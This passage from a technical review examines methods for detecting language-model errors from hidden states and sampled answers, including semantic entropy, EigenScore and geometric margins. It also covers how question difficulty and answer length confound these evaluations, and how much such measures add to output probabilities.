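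Another experiment raises doubts about whether these scores measure anything specific to the model that gave the answers. Ding and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat answer questions from three datasets, then fed the text of its answers to Llama-2-7B and computed the scores from Llama's hidden states. EigenWD still had an average AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.669 for lexical similarity. So a second model's hidden states can compare texts well. The spread of a model's own hidden states may work for the same reason, without revealing any instability that the answers don't already show.

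### Spread in meaning

Semantic entropy, one of the measures of certainty in *HACK*, compares the meanings of the answers directly. Once a second model has grouped the answers by meaning, the score is the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ꜀ p(c) ln p(c)

In the discrete version, p(c) is simply the share of answers in group c. The full version also uses the probabilities of the tokens.

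One of the questions in *INSIDE* was where the body best absorbs iron. LLaMA-7B's ten answers fall into three groups: six name the intestine, two name the liver, and two name fat or fatty tissue. The semantic entropy is 0.95. Its exponential, 2.6, is an effective number of meanings in the same sense as effective rank. The main difference is that semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing, while effective rank allows for degrees of similarity.

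This difference had little effect on error detection in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where the average AUROCs of semantic entropy and effective rank were within about 0.005 of each other for all three models. Chen and colleagues report a larger gap on CoQA with LLaMA-7B, where EigenScore reached 0.712 and semantic entropy 0.649. However, they took the semantic entropy figure from another paper, so the two methods may not have scored the same answers.

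Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimate this spread without repeated sampling once they are trained. To build one, researchers sample several answers to each of many questions, calculate the semantic entropy for each question, and train a small classifier to predict from a single hidden state whether that entropy is high or low. Training requires no correctness labels. But because the probe learns to predict disagreement, even a perfect probe would give a low risk score to any wrong answer that the model repeats consistently.

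### What sampling costs

Generating an answer takes about one forward pass (one run through all the layers) per token. For answers of 20 tokens, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Answers | Forward passes | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1 | 20 | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | 20 | A small classifier |
| EigenScore or effective rank | 10 | 200 | One small matrix calculation |
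| AvgWD or EigenWD | 10 | 200 | 45 transport problems |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 200 | A second model compares up to 45 pairs of answers |

Sampling takes up nearly all of the time needed for EigenScore, and calculating the score took only 0.06 seconds. A computer can generate the ten answers in parallel, so they don't take ten times as long as one. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, effective rank and EigenScore took an average of 9.5 seconds per question, and semantic entropy took 11.7.

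Sampling extra answers may not always be worth the added computation. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, calculated a score from the distribution of token entropies within a single answer. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference in performance between this score and methods that use several samples.

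### Errors that repeat in every sample

None of these measures can detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because there is no spread to measure. Chen and colleagues give a clear example from LLaMA-7B and compare it with a correct answer.

| | Most Stanley Cup wins | Princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, in every sample | The Detroit Red Wings | Electors |
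| Correct answer | Montreal Canadiens | Prince-electors |
| EigenScore | −2.63 | −2.63 |
| Lexical similarity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy averaged over the answers | 0.025 | 0.027 |

Both EigenScores are far below the threshold of −1.74, so the method accepts both answers. Other spread measures can't separate the two either, because whenever all the sampled answers have the same wording, the effective rank is 1 and both AvgWD and semantic entropy are zero. EigenScore can still vary slightly with the length of the vector, but with ten sampled answers, doubling that length would raise the score by only about 0.06.

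How often this happens depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 90%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all ten samples are wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the wrong answer to 98.8% and the chance of ten identical errors to 88%. A higher temperature exposes more of these errors, but it also makes correct answers vary. With Mistral-7B, the average AUROC of effective rank was about 0.78 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 2, even with the best choice of layers at each temperature.

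Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing how the model generates its answers. The second-to-last layer often contains extreme values, which they suspected make the model overconfident. Their method clips the highest and lowest 0.2% of each neuron's values, using cutoffs set from 3,000 recent tokens. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests. The gain is small, and the tests covered all errors, so they don't show how many repeated errors the change exposed.

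Refining the spread calculation cannot solve this. A detector has to either disturb the model, as Liu and colleagues did in their noise experiments, or find a sign of error in a single hidden state.

### Distance from the states of correct answers

Density-based methods compare a single hidden state with a reference set of states from other questions, and assume that a state far from the set is more likely to lead to an error. Strictly speaking, they measure unfamiliarity rather than instability, because they don't track any change in the state. Their advantage is that they can give a high risk score to an answer that never varies across samples.

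The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. With μ as the average of the reference states and Σ as their covariance matrix, the score for a state h is

U(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This measure divides the distance in each direction by the reference states' standard deviation in that direction, then squares the result. Suppose the reference states have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A state 2 units from the centre scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second.

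Early versions, such as those in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer before measuring the distance. One variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, also measures the state's distance to a large general collection of text and subtracts it, so that the state doesn't score highly just for being rare. These methods did poorly on generated text, often worse than trivial baselines.

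In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) changed the method by building the reference set only from answers that passed a quality threshold and by measuring each token's distance separately before averaging. They calculated these average distances at every layer, compressed them into ten numbers and trained a linear regression on those numbers to predict answer quality. They used separate parts of the training data for the reference states and the regression.

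They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on eleven datasets and report a substantial improvement over existing methods, including on unfamiliar kinds of data. One version of the regression also receives the probability of the whole answer, so its success can't be credited to distance alone. Like the CCPS classifier, the regression learns how to weigh its inputs, so it could count a large distance at some layers in an answer's favor.

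*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) replaces the single centre with a more flexible model of where factual states lie, and flags states in low-density regions. Its training pushes the states of hallucinated answers into those regions. As with the trained encoder in *Shaking to Reveal*, good separation after this training is not evidence that errors naturally lie in unfamiliar regions.

### Distance to the nearest memorised fact

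A single centre can be a poor summary of everything a model knows, since the states for different facts may form many separate clusters. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose that each memorised fact has its own basin, a region in which the model's computation moves towards the same state. Their geometric margin is the distance from a hidden state h to the nearest basin centre mᵢ:

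δ = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

A large margin suggests that the model has no stored fact to draw on. The researchers first tested this in a setting where they knew exactly what the model had learned. They invented 1,600 entities, each with a five-digit code, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to recall the codes. They averaged the final-layer states from several wordings of each question to find the centres, and measured the margin just before the model wrote the first digit.

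In this task, codes the model had learned all had margins below 32, and invented codes for entities it had never seen all had margins above 104. A threshold between those values, using only a single hidden state, would therefore catch every invented code without rejecting a correct answer. Output entropy worked far less well because the model was confident in some of its errors. About 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy, so a threshold low enough to catch every invented code would also have rejected 99.5% of the correct answers.

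The separation depended on the kind of error and on when the researchers measured it. When the prompt contained a code that contradicted the learned one, the nearest centre still belonged to the right entity in 96% of cases, and the AUROC was below 0.75. The researchers also followed 60 unseen entities through the whole answer, and 31 drifted into the basin of a memorised code. The model was more confident in those cases, with an entropy of 0.16 compared with 0.44 for the rest.

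Liang and colleagues then asked the original model, without the extra training, 196 ordinary questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly. They report an AUROC of 1.000 for the margin and 0.622 for entropy, but they built the centres from those same 149 correct answers. They therefore compared each correct answer with a centre made from its own question, while the wrong answers had no centre of their own. If someone had labelled the answers at random and built centres for those labelled correct, the AUROC would still have been close to 1, as long as rewording a question moves the hidden state less than changing the question does.

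The fairer test used centres from the capitals alone and applied them to the other questions.

| Questions tested | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 0.171 | 1.000 |
| Continents | 0.528 | 0.512 |
| Both together | 0.849 | 0.670 |

The combined AUROC of 0.849 is higher than the figure for either group, so it must come mainly from comparisons between a language question and a continent question. The margin separated the two kinds of question, and the model happened to do better on one of them. Question type also strongly predicted errors in the full set. The model got 115 of the 120 capitals right but only 34 of the other 76 questions, so a rule that flagged every question not about a capital would have an AUROC of 0.83 without using any hidden states.

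The researchers also tested the margin on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, where the model answered only 59 correctly. With centres from those 59 answers, the AUROC was 0.858, inflated in the same way as before. With centres from the capitals, it was 0.476, slightly below chance.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the margin doesn't extend to questions on which the model has learned a common misconception, because the misconception can have its own well-formed basin. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) supports this, finding that competing answers to such questions form separate, high-confidence basins. A model that has firmly learned a false answer could therefore produce a familiar hidden state and give the same answer in every sample, so neither distance nor spread measures would detect the error.

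## Separating instability from question difficulty

The geometric margin of Liang and colleagues ranked answers much better when two kinds of question were pooled than within either kind, because it mainly separated the two kinds. Question difficulty can make any instability measure look more accurate in the same way. Hard questions lead to more errors and may also lead to less stable hidden states. Instability would then predict errors even if it were unrelated to whether a particular answer was right.

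### How a useless measure can look useful

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Its hidden states are unstable on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, whether or not the answer is correct.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Unstable answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Unstable and wrong | 2 | 48 | 50 |
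| Stable and wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| AUROC of instability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

Over all 200 questions, 50% of the unstable answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the stable ones. But among questions of the same difficulty, instability makes no difference to the error rate. Both stable and unstable answers are wrong 10% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. A rule that ignored the hidden states and flagged every hard question would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.77.

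The AUROC compares every wrong answer with every correct one, and Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits these pairs by whether both answers belong to the same problem:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. The formula works for any grouping, including the easy and hard groups in the example. There, 3,300 of the 9,100 pairs have both answers in the same group, and the AUROC for these pairs is 0.5. The other 5,800 pairs compare an easy question with a hard one, and their AUROC is 0.76. When a study collects only one answer per question, no pair has two answers to the same question, so the AUROC depends only on comparisons between different questions.

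*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It tests a probe on RAGTruth, a dataset in which some tasks produce more hallucinations than others. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 when all tasks were pooled and 0.859 when averaged over tasks.

### Shared and model-specific difficulty

A question can be hard for nearly everyone, or it can be hard for one model because of gaps in what that model learned. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, measured both kinds of difficulty on the same problems, which came from the AMC, a mathematics contest for school students. The students' results gave each problem a human difficulty rating. For the model's own difficulty, the researchers had it attempt each problem K times and took the share of correct answers:

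s = (number of correct answers) / K

They then trained linear probes on hidden states recorded after the model read the problem but before it wrote anything. Across five model settings, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human difficulty ratings, where 1 means both rank the problems in the same order. The correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. A baseline that used only the words of the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate.

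Two other studies found that hidden states represent shared difficulty. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe could sort mathematics problems by their annotated difficulty, and that it placed GSM8K's school problems at the easy end. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested 60 models and found a best correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of AMC problems. The best correlation was 0.58 for GSM8K, where the ratings came from the results of many language models. Some of this gap may reflect a narrower range of difficulty in GSM8K.

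A score computed from hidden states can therefore easily pick up shared difficulty unintentionally. But human ratings are an imperfect way to control for difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. As they raised the effort, the correlation between human difficulty ratings and their probe's predictions of how hard each problem was for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model was solving more of the problems that people find hard, so human ratings became a worse measure of what was hard for the model.

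### When an adjustment removes a real effect

Adjusting for the model's own success rate can hide a real effect, even though it seems like a more exact control. Suppose, in a second example, that instability causes the errors. As before, hard questions produce unstable states 80% of the time and easy ones 20% of the time. Each question produces the same kind of state at every attempt. Regardless of difficulty, 60% of answers from unstable states are wrong, compared with 10% of answers from stable states.

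| Answers compared | AUROC of instability |
|---|---|
| All questions | 0.77 |
| Easy questions only | 0.75 |
| Hard questions only | 0.66 |
| Questions with a 40% success rate | 0.5 |
| Questions with a 90% success rate | 0.5 |

Grouping the questions by shared difficulty leaves most of the effect in place. Grouping them by the model's success rate removes it completely. Every question with an unstable state has a success rate of 40% and every question with a stable state has one of 90%, so instability does not vary within either group. A researcher who saw only the last two rows would wrongly conclude that instability was unrelated to the errors.

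Adjusting for shared difficulty tests whether instability helps predict errors beyond what people could have guessed from the question, while adjusting for the model's own success rate tests whether instability carries information about the particular attempt. If instability stops predicting errors only after the second adjustment, difficulty may have caused both the instability and the errors, or caused the instability, which then caused the errors.

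Some evidence suggests that a model's internal representation of difficulty affects its answers. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the "easy" direction their probe found, and the model solved more problems on a 500-problem mathematics test. However, the unshifted model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, while the shifted one wrote shorter answers and more code. The gain may therefore come from a change in answer style, and the experiment did not measure instability.

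### Predicting errors from the question alone

One way to estimate how much question difficulty could explain is to predict a model's errors without using its answers. In *DRIFT*, a probe that used only the question did nearly as well as one that also used the answer. But the hidden state after a question reflects both the question and what the model knows, so the success of such a probe doesn't show which of them matters.

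Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-2-7B would hallucinate in response to a query, using the model's hidden states after it had read the query. The classifier was 82.55% accurate for question answering. When they replaced Llama's hidden states with those of Mistral-7B, another company's model, it still predicted Llama's errors with 81.00% accuracy. The loss was also small in three other tasks, from 1.7 percentage points for dialogue to 3.8 for translation. Most of the useful information was therefore not specific to Llama. But it may not all have come from the wording of the question, because models trained on similar text probably lack many of the same facts.

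*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of predicting whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The first is a classifier that uses only the question's text, which a separate OpenAI embedding model turns into a vector representing its meaning. The second is a probe that uses a single direction in the language model's hidden states, from the average state for wrongly answered questions to the average for correctly answered ones. Both were trained on TriviaQA. The table lists the text classifier's AUROC first, then the probe's.

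| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Countries of cities | Olympic medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 / 0.804 | 0.630 / 0.722 | 0.663 / 0.732 | 0.623 / 0.680 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.759 / 0.826 | 0.583 / 0.708 | 0.672 / 0.880 | 0.568 / 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.807 / 0.758 | 0.723 / 0.800 | 0.708 / 0.842 | 0.622 / 0.586 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models tested. On the other three factual datasets, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. This suggests that the hidden states contained information that transferred better to new kinds of question than the information the text classifier used. That information might still reflect the questions themselves more than how well the model had learned each fact. The highest-scoring correct answers about birth years included Darwin's and Einstein's, so the probe may partly have measured fame.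 Neither method predicted success on GSM8K much better than chance.

Even crude features of a question can sometimes predict whether a model will answer it correctly. When Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would solve mathematics problems, the number of words in the problem gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe on the model's hidden states. For the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe was far better, with 0.84 compared with 0.61 for word count. Researchers therefore need to run such baselines for each model and dataset.

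### Subtracting the question's contribution

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) turns this comparison into a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), which estimates how much of a probe's performance could be obtained from the question alone.

A probe can learn several shortcuts for predicting errors. If a model does worse on history than on science, the probe can predict more errors just by recognising history questions. It can also use the type of question. Llama-3-8B answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset correctly, but only 40% of those that asked for a number. Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. The ParaRel dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about fields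 of work have this problem, a probe can learn to predict an error for any such question.

To calculate AQE, Seo and colleagues first have the large model answer the questions, and they grade its answers. They record its hidden state s at the point where the answer begins and train a small neural network φ to predict from s whether the answer is correct. They then give the same questions to sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and train a separate network φ′ to predict the large model's errors from the encoder's vector s′. AQE is the score of this second network, and they subtract it from the score of the probe:

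model-side contribution ≈ AUROC(φ(s)) − AUROC(φ′(s′))

The next table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, with AUROC multiplied by 100. "Separate domains" means that the test questions came from domains absent from the training data.

| Dataset | Question alone (AQE) | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel, separate domains | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 |
| Mintaka | 66.67 | 77.09 | 10.42 |
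| Mintaka, separate domains and fewer question types | 61.62 | 72.79 | 11.17 |
| Explain | 69.40 | 84.68 | 15.28 |
| Explain, separate domains | 61.89 | 68.55 | 6.66 |

(The gap of 10.42 for Mintaka is the difference between the two AUROCs. The paper prints 8.54, which does not match them.)

On ParaRel, a small encoder with almost no factual knowledge predicted the large model's errors nearly as well as a probe on the large model's own hidden states. When the training and test questions came from different domains, the encoder lost most of its predictive ability, and the probe's AUROC also fell by more than 18 points. This is strong evidence that the probe's original score depended heavily on recognising the domain. Seo and colleagues found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where a predictor using only the question scored 85.98 on ParaRel with shared domains and 53.29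 with separate ones.

They also conclude from the larger gaps that probes use more model-side information once question-side shortcuts are gone. This conclusion is weaker. The gap fell by more than half on Explain, which asks for a description of a person, place or work. Where the gap did grow, the reason may be that AQE assumes the two contributions add up, but AUROCs generally aren't additive.

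A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a model-side signal has an AUROC of 70 by itself and is independent of the question-side signal among correct answers and among wrong ones. Each signal is normally distributed, with the same spread in both groups. If the question-side signal alone has an AUROC of 82.6, the best combination of the two reaches 85.9, a gap of about 3 points. If the question-side signal alone has an AUROC of 57.6, the combination reaches 71.2, a gap of about 14 points, which is more than four times as large even though the model-side signal is the same.

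AQE also assumes that the sentence encoder captures all the question-side information. If the encoder misses something, such as how many steps a problem requires, the subtraction attributes it to the model. A better encoder might shrink the gap or even make it negative. The gap would be negative for most of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, although their probe was simpler. The encoder's network is also trained on the tested model's errors, so it can learn, for example, that the model is weak in history. AQE counts that weakness as question-side information.

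Seo and colleagues do not apply the subtraction to confidence scores, arguing that a single number is unlikely to carry much information about the question. That argument is unreliable for instability scores, most of which are also single numbers. In the first invented example, instability is a single yes-or-no value, yet all of its apparent success comes from difficulty. A better test would be to train one classifier on the encoder's vector and another on the vector plus the instability score, then compare their results on new questions.

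### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

A simpler control is to sort the questions into difficulty levels and calculate the AUROC within each. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) did this with the five official levels of MATH, comparing a probe with a judge score based on the probability of the answer "yes". Error rates ranged from 3.7% to 74.8% across the 15 combinations of three models and five levels, and the probe had the higher AUROC in all 15, by 0.021 to 0.188. The probe's advantage was therefore not limited to easy problems. But the paper gives no uncertainty ranges for the individual levels and notes that the levels are the dataset's own labels, not measurements of difficulty.

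Imprecise difficulty labels seriously weaken this control. In the first invented example, suppose that someone mislabels 20 randomly chosen easy questions as hard and 20 randomly chosen hard ones as easy. Instability then has an AUROC of 0.65 among the questions labelled easy and 0.60 among those labelled hard, although its AUROC is 0.5 at each true level of difficulty. Dividing the questions into more difficulty levels helps only if the labels are accurate, and it leaves fewer answers in each group.

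### Comparing answers to the same question

Researchers can avoid difficulty labels by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) and *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) both calculate an AUROC for each question that has at least one right and one wrong answer, and average over those questions. Any score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it is the same for every answer to that question.

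Controlling for question difficulty can overturn a result. Some researchers had reported that hidden states predict success from the first few tokens of a long chain of reasoning. Bulut reconstructed the closest of these studies on public data and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496 at that point, and it was also statistically indistinguishable from chance at the other nine points tested. Training a probe specifically to separate attempts at the same problem yielded a small average signal, but most of it came from three problems on which the model rarely failed.

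*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more positive result with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe scored the model's attempts at logic questions using the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. In 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. If the pairs are independent, the true rate is plausibly between about 64% and 84%. The result shows that hidden states can carry information about an attempt beyond the question's difficulty. However, a language model trained to make the same prediction from the text of those 48 tokens did about as well, and the same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and with another version of Ouro.

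Both experiments tested plain probes. The same test could be used on instability measures that give each answer its own value, such as flip distance or path length, but not on measures of spread such as EigenScore and semantic entropy. Those give the same value to all the answers sampled for a question, so their AUROC within a question is always 0.5, even if they help identify questions the model cannot answer.

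Comparing answers to the same question also excludes every question that the model always gets wrong, since the model gives no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. This leaves out overconfident errors that the model repeats in every sample, so the strictest control for difficulty cannot be used on some of the errors for which a new warning signal would be most valuable.

### Testing on unfamiliar domains

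Seo and colleagues kept the training and test domains apart, so a probe couldn't memorise which domains had high error rates. The test questions still differ in difficulty, though, and a probe can use signs of difficulty that the domains share, such as a rare name or a complicated sentence. A lower score in the new domain can also mean that the probe learned a real sign of correctness that takes a different form there.

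Separating training domains from test domains has no effect on an instability measure that doesn't use a trained classifier, because the measure has no training data. If the measure is higher in domains where the model makes more errors, pooling the domains will still inflate its AUROC. Calculating the AUROC within each test domain avoids this problem.

### Including difficulty in a regression

A regression can take several aspects of difficulty into account at once. In its simplest form, it models the odds of an error as

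log [P(error) / (1 − P(error))] = β₀ + β₁ · difficulty + β₂ · instability

If β₂ is zero, instability adds no predictive information beyond difficulty in this regression. Researchers can also fit the regression with and without instability and compare the AUROCs on new questions. Including output probabilities in the baseline, as Li and colleagues did, tests a different rival explanation.

Bulut used this approach with two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems. The baseline contained the official difficulty level, the topic, five simple counts from the problem's text and the model's identity. The full version added 15 features of the first 512 tokens of reasoning, including entropy, differences between successive steps and the geometry of the hidden states. Bulut fixed the features and the success criterion in advance and used the 17 test problems only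 once.

The baseline predicted whether the model would eventually solve the problem with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the full version. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test found no clear benefit but could not rule out a substantial one. With Gemma, the baseline already separated every solved test problem from every unsolved one, which left little room for improvement. When Bulut repeated the analysis with shorter and longer stretches of reasoning, eight of the ten estimated gains were negative and none was clearly different from zero.

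A regression corrects only for the difficulty that its ratings capture. If the ratings are noisy, it will attribute some of the effect of difficulty to instability, as happened with the mislabelled groups. If the ratings come from the model's own success rate, the regression may remove an effect that works through instability.

### Answer length

Answer length can create a false relationship between instability and errors, much as question difficulty can. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, a one-sentence answer will be wrong 5% of the time and a ten-sentence answer about 40% of the time. Many instability measures, including Ding and colleagues' dispersion score, also change with length.

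*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that response length had a large effect on errors in RAGTruth. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Length can inflate an uncertainty measure's apparent success only if it is related to both the errors and the measure. The measures in this study did not depend consistently on length, so length does not necessarily explain their success.

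If a grader's mistakes depend on answer length, length can appear to predict errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyses this problem. A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. In a GSM8K experiment by Kirin that limited solutions to 224 tokens, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.687. Adding hidden states to length and token confidence raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797. This looks like a gain beyond length, but many of the errors were probably solutions that had run out of space. In a later run on 600 other problems with the same limit, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be graded were correct.

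Comparing answers of similar length, or adding length to a regression, removes this confound. But if a model writes more because its reasoning is going wrong, adjusting for length also discards some of the evidence of that error. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, and that its longer responses were less often correct.

### Controls in studies of instability measures

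Several studies of instability measures partially control for difficulty. Khanmohammadi and colleagues averaged CCPS results over exam subjects, which leaves differences in difficulty between questions within a subject uncontrolled. Srey and colleagues tested SIVR on unfamiliar datasets.

Tong and colleagues used a stricter control. The questions in ScientistQA hardly vary in domain or type, and the researchers selected ones whose facts the model knew. The changes caused by removing keywords predicted errors on these questions with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78. The questions could still differ in difficulty because of the number and complexity of their clues.

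Other measures did much worse on the same dataset. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested them on answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Facts known | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (plain probe) | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| ICR probe | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 |

The ICR probe did far better on the ordinary question sets that Zhang and colleagues used. Its fall to 0.573 would be expected if much of its earlier success came from differences between questions. But the errors in ScientistQA are also unusual, since the model has often learned the relevant facts but combines them wrongly, and the ICR probe may be poor at detecting such errors.

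*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) examined the geometry of hidden states within single domains, so differences between domains cannot explain its results. For the most severe factual errors in mathematics, two measures based on the similarity between an answer's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.92. In history and counting, a measure based on attention did best, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65 respectively. The best layers were 30 and 31 for mathematics and 14 to 16 for history and counting. A researcher would therefore need labelled answers from each domain to choose the measure and layer.

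## Testing what instability adds to output probabilities and plain probes

Even on questions of equal difficulty, an instability measure may predict only errors that the model's output probabilities already predict. Anyone who can read hidden states can also read those probabilities with almost no extra computation. The measure's practical usefulness therefore depends on its incremental value, which is how much prediction improves when researchers add it to a classifier that already uses output probabilities and other signals.

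### How to calculate incremental value

Researchers first train a baseline classifier to predict errors from output-side signals. They then train a second classifier on the same signals plus the internal measure, and test both on the same held-out answers. If S* stands for the baseline signals and H for the internal measure, the incremental value is

Δ = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

The test has to use held-out answers because an extra input nearly always improves the fit to the training data, even if the input is pure noise. On new answers, a useless input leaves the AUROC about the same or lowers it slightly.

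A high AUROC for the instability measure alone does not show that it adds anything to the baseline, because the two may carry the same information. The table shows what an instability measure would add to an output-side signal with an AUROC of 0.80 in four hypothetical cases. Each signal is normally distributed, with the same spread among correct answers as among wrong ones. The correlation is between the two signals within each of these groups.

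| AUROC of instability alone | Correlation with the output-side signal | AUROC of both together | Incremental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

In the third case, instability is just a noisy copy of the output-side signal. In the last case, instability cannot predict errors on its own, but it tracks variation in the output-side signal that is unrelated to errors, so the classifier can subtract that variation.

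Standalone scores are more informative about what an internal measure adds when it scores higher than the baseline, because a well-fitted combination should do at least as well as the better of the two. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.852 for features based on how hidden states change between late steps of reasoning, and at most 0.765 for entropy, token rank and top probability at the boundaries between steps. Adding the features to those three signals would therefore probably raise AUROC by about 0.09 or more, but the gain might be smaller over a baseline that also included the text or the agreement between samples.

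Hidden states do not always predict correctness better than output probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the advantage of hidden states depended on the dataset. On three ordinary question sets, the probability that Qwen2-7B gave to an answer being true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, and a score based on distances between hidden states had 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, the probability had an AUROC of 0.48 and the distance score had 0.93.

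### Hidden states against a strong baseline

Li and colleagues directly measured what instability adds to a much broader baseline than most earlier work used. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier, a code from a public catalogue. A response counted as an error only if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The task therefore tests for fabrication rather than general accuracy, since a real identifier for the wrong technique was not counted as an error. The second task used four-option multiple-choice questions.

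On the recall task, Qwen gave 8,664 usable responses with an error rate of 8.0%, and Llama gave 8,810 with an error rate of 3.8%. On the multiple-choice task, each model gave about 1,750 usable responses, with error rates of 18% for Qwen and 19% for Llama. The baseline combined five blocks of information.

| Block | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers in the response | The chosen letter |
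| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Length of the options and their overlap in wording |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Scores of the four letters, entropy, agreement between samples |
| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all four options |

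For the internal measure, the researchers took hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through the model. They used the state at the answer letter in the multiple-choice task and averaged the states over the identifier's tokens in the recall task.

A classifier that combines all these inputs can give the smaller ones almost no weight, because a hidden state has thousands of values and some other inputs have only a few. Kirin ran into this problem with the looped model Ouro. Compressing 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of surface features left the surface features with about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe behaved like one that used only hidden states.

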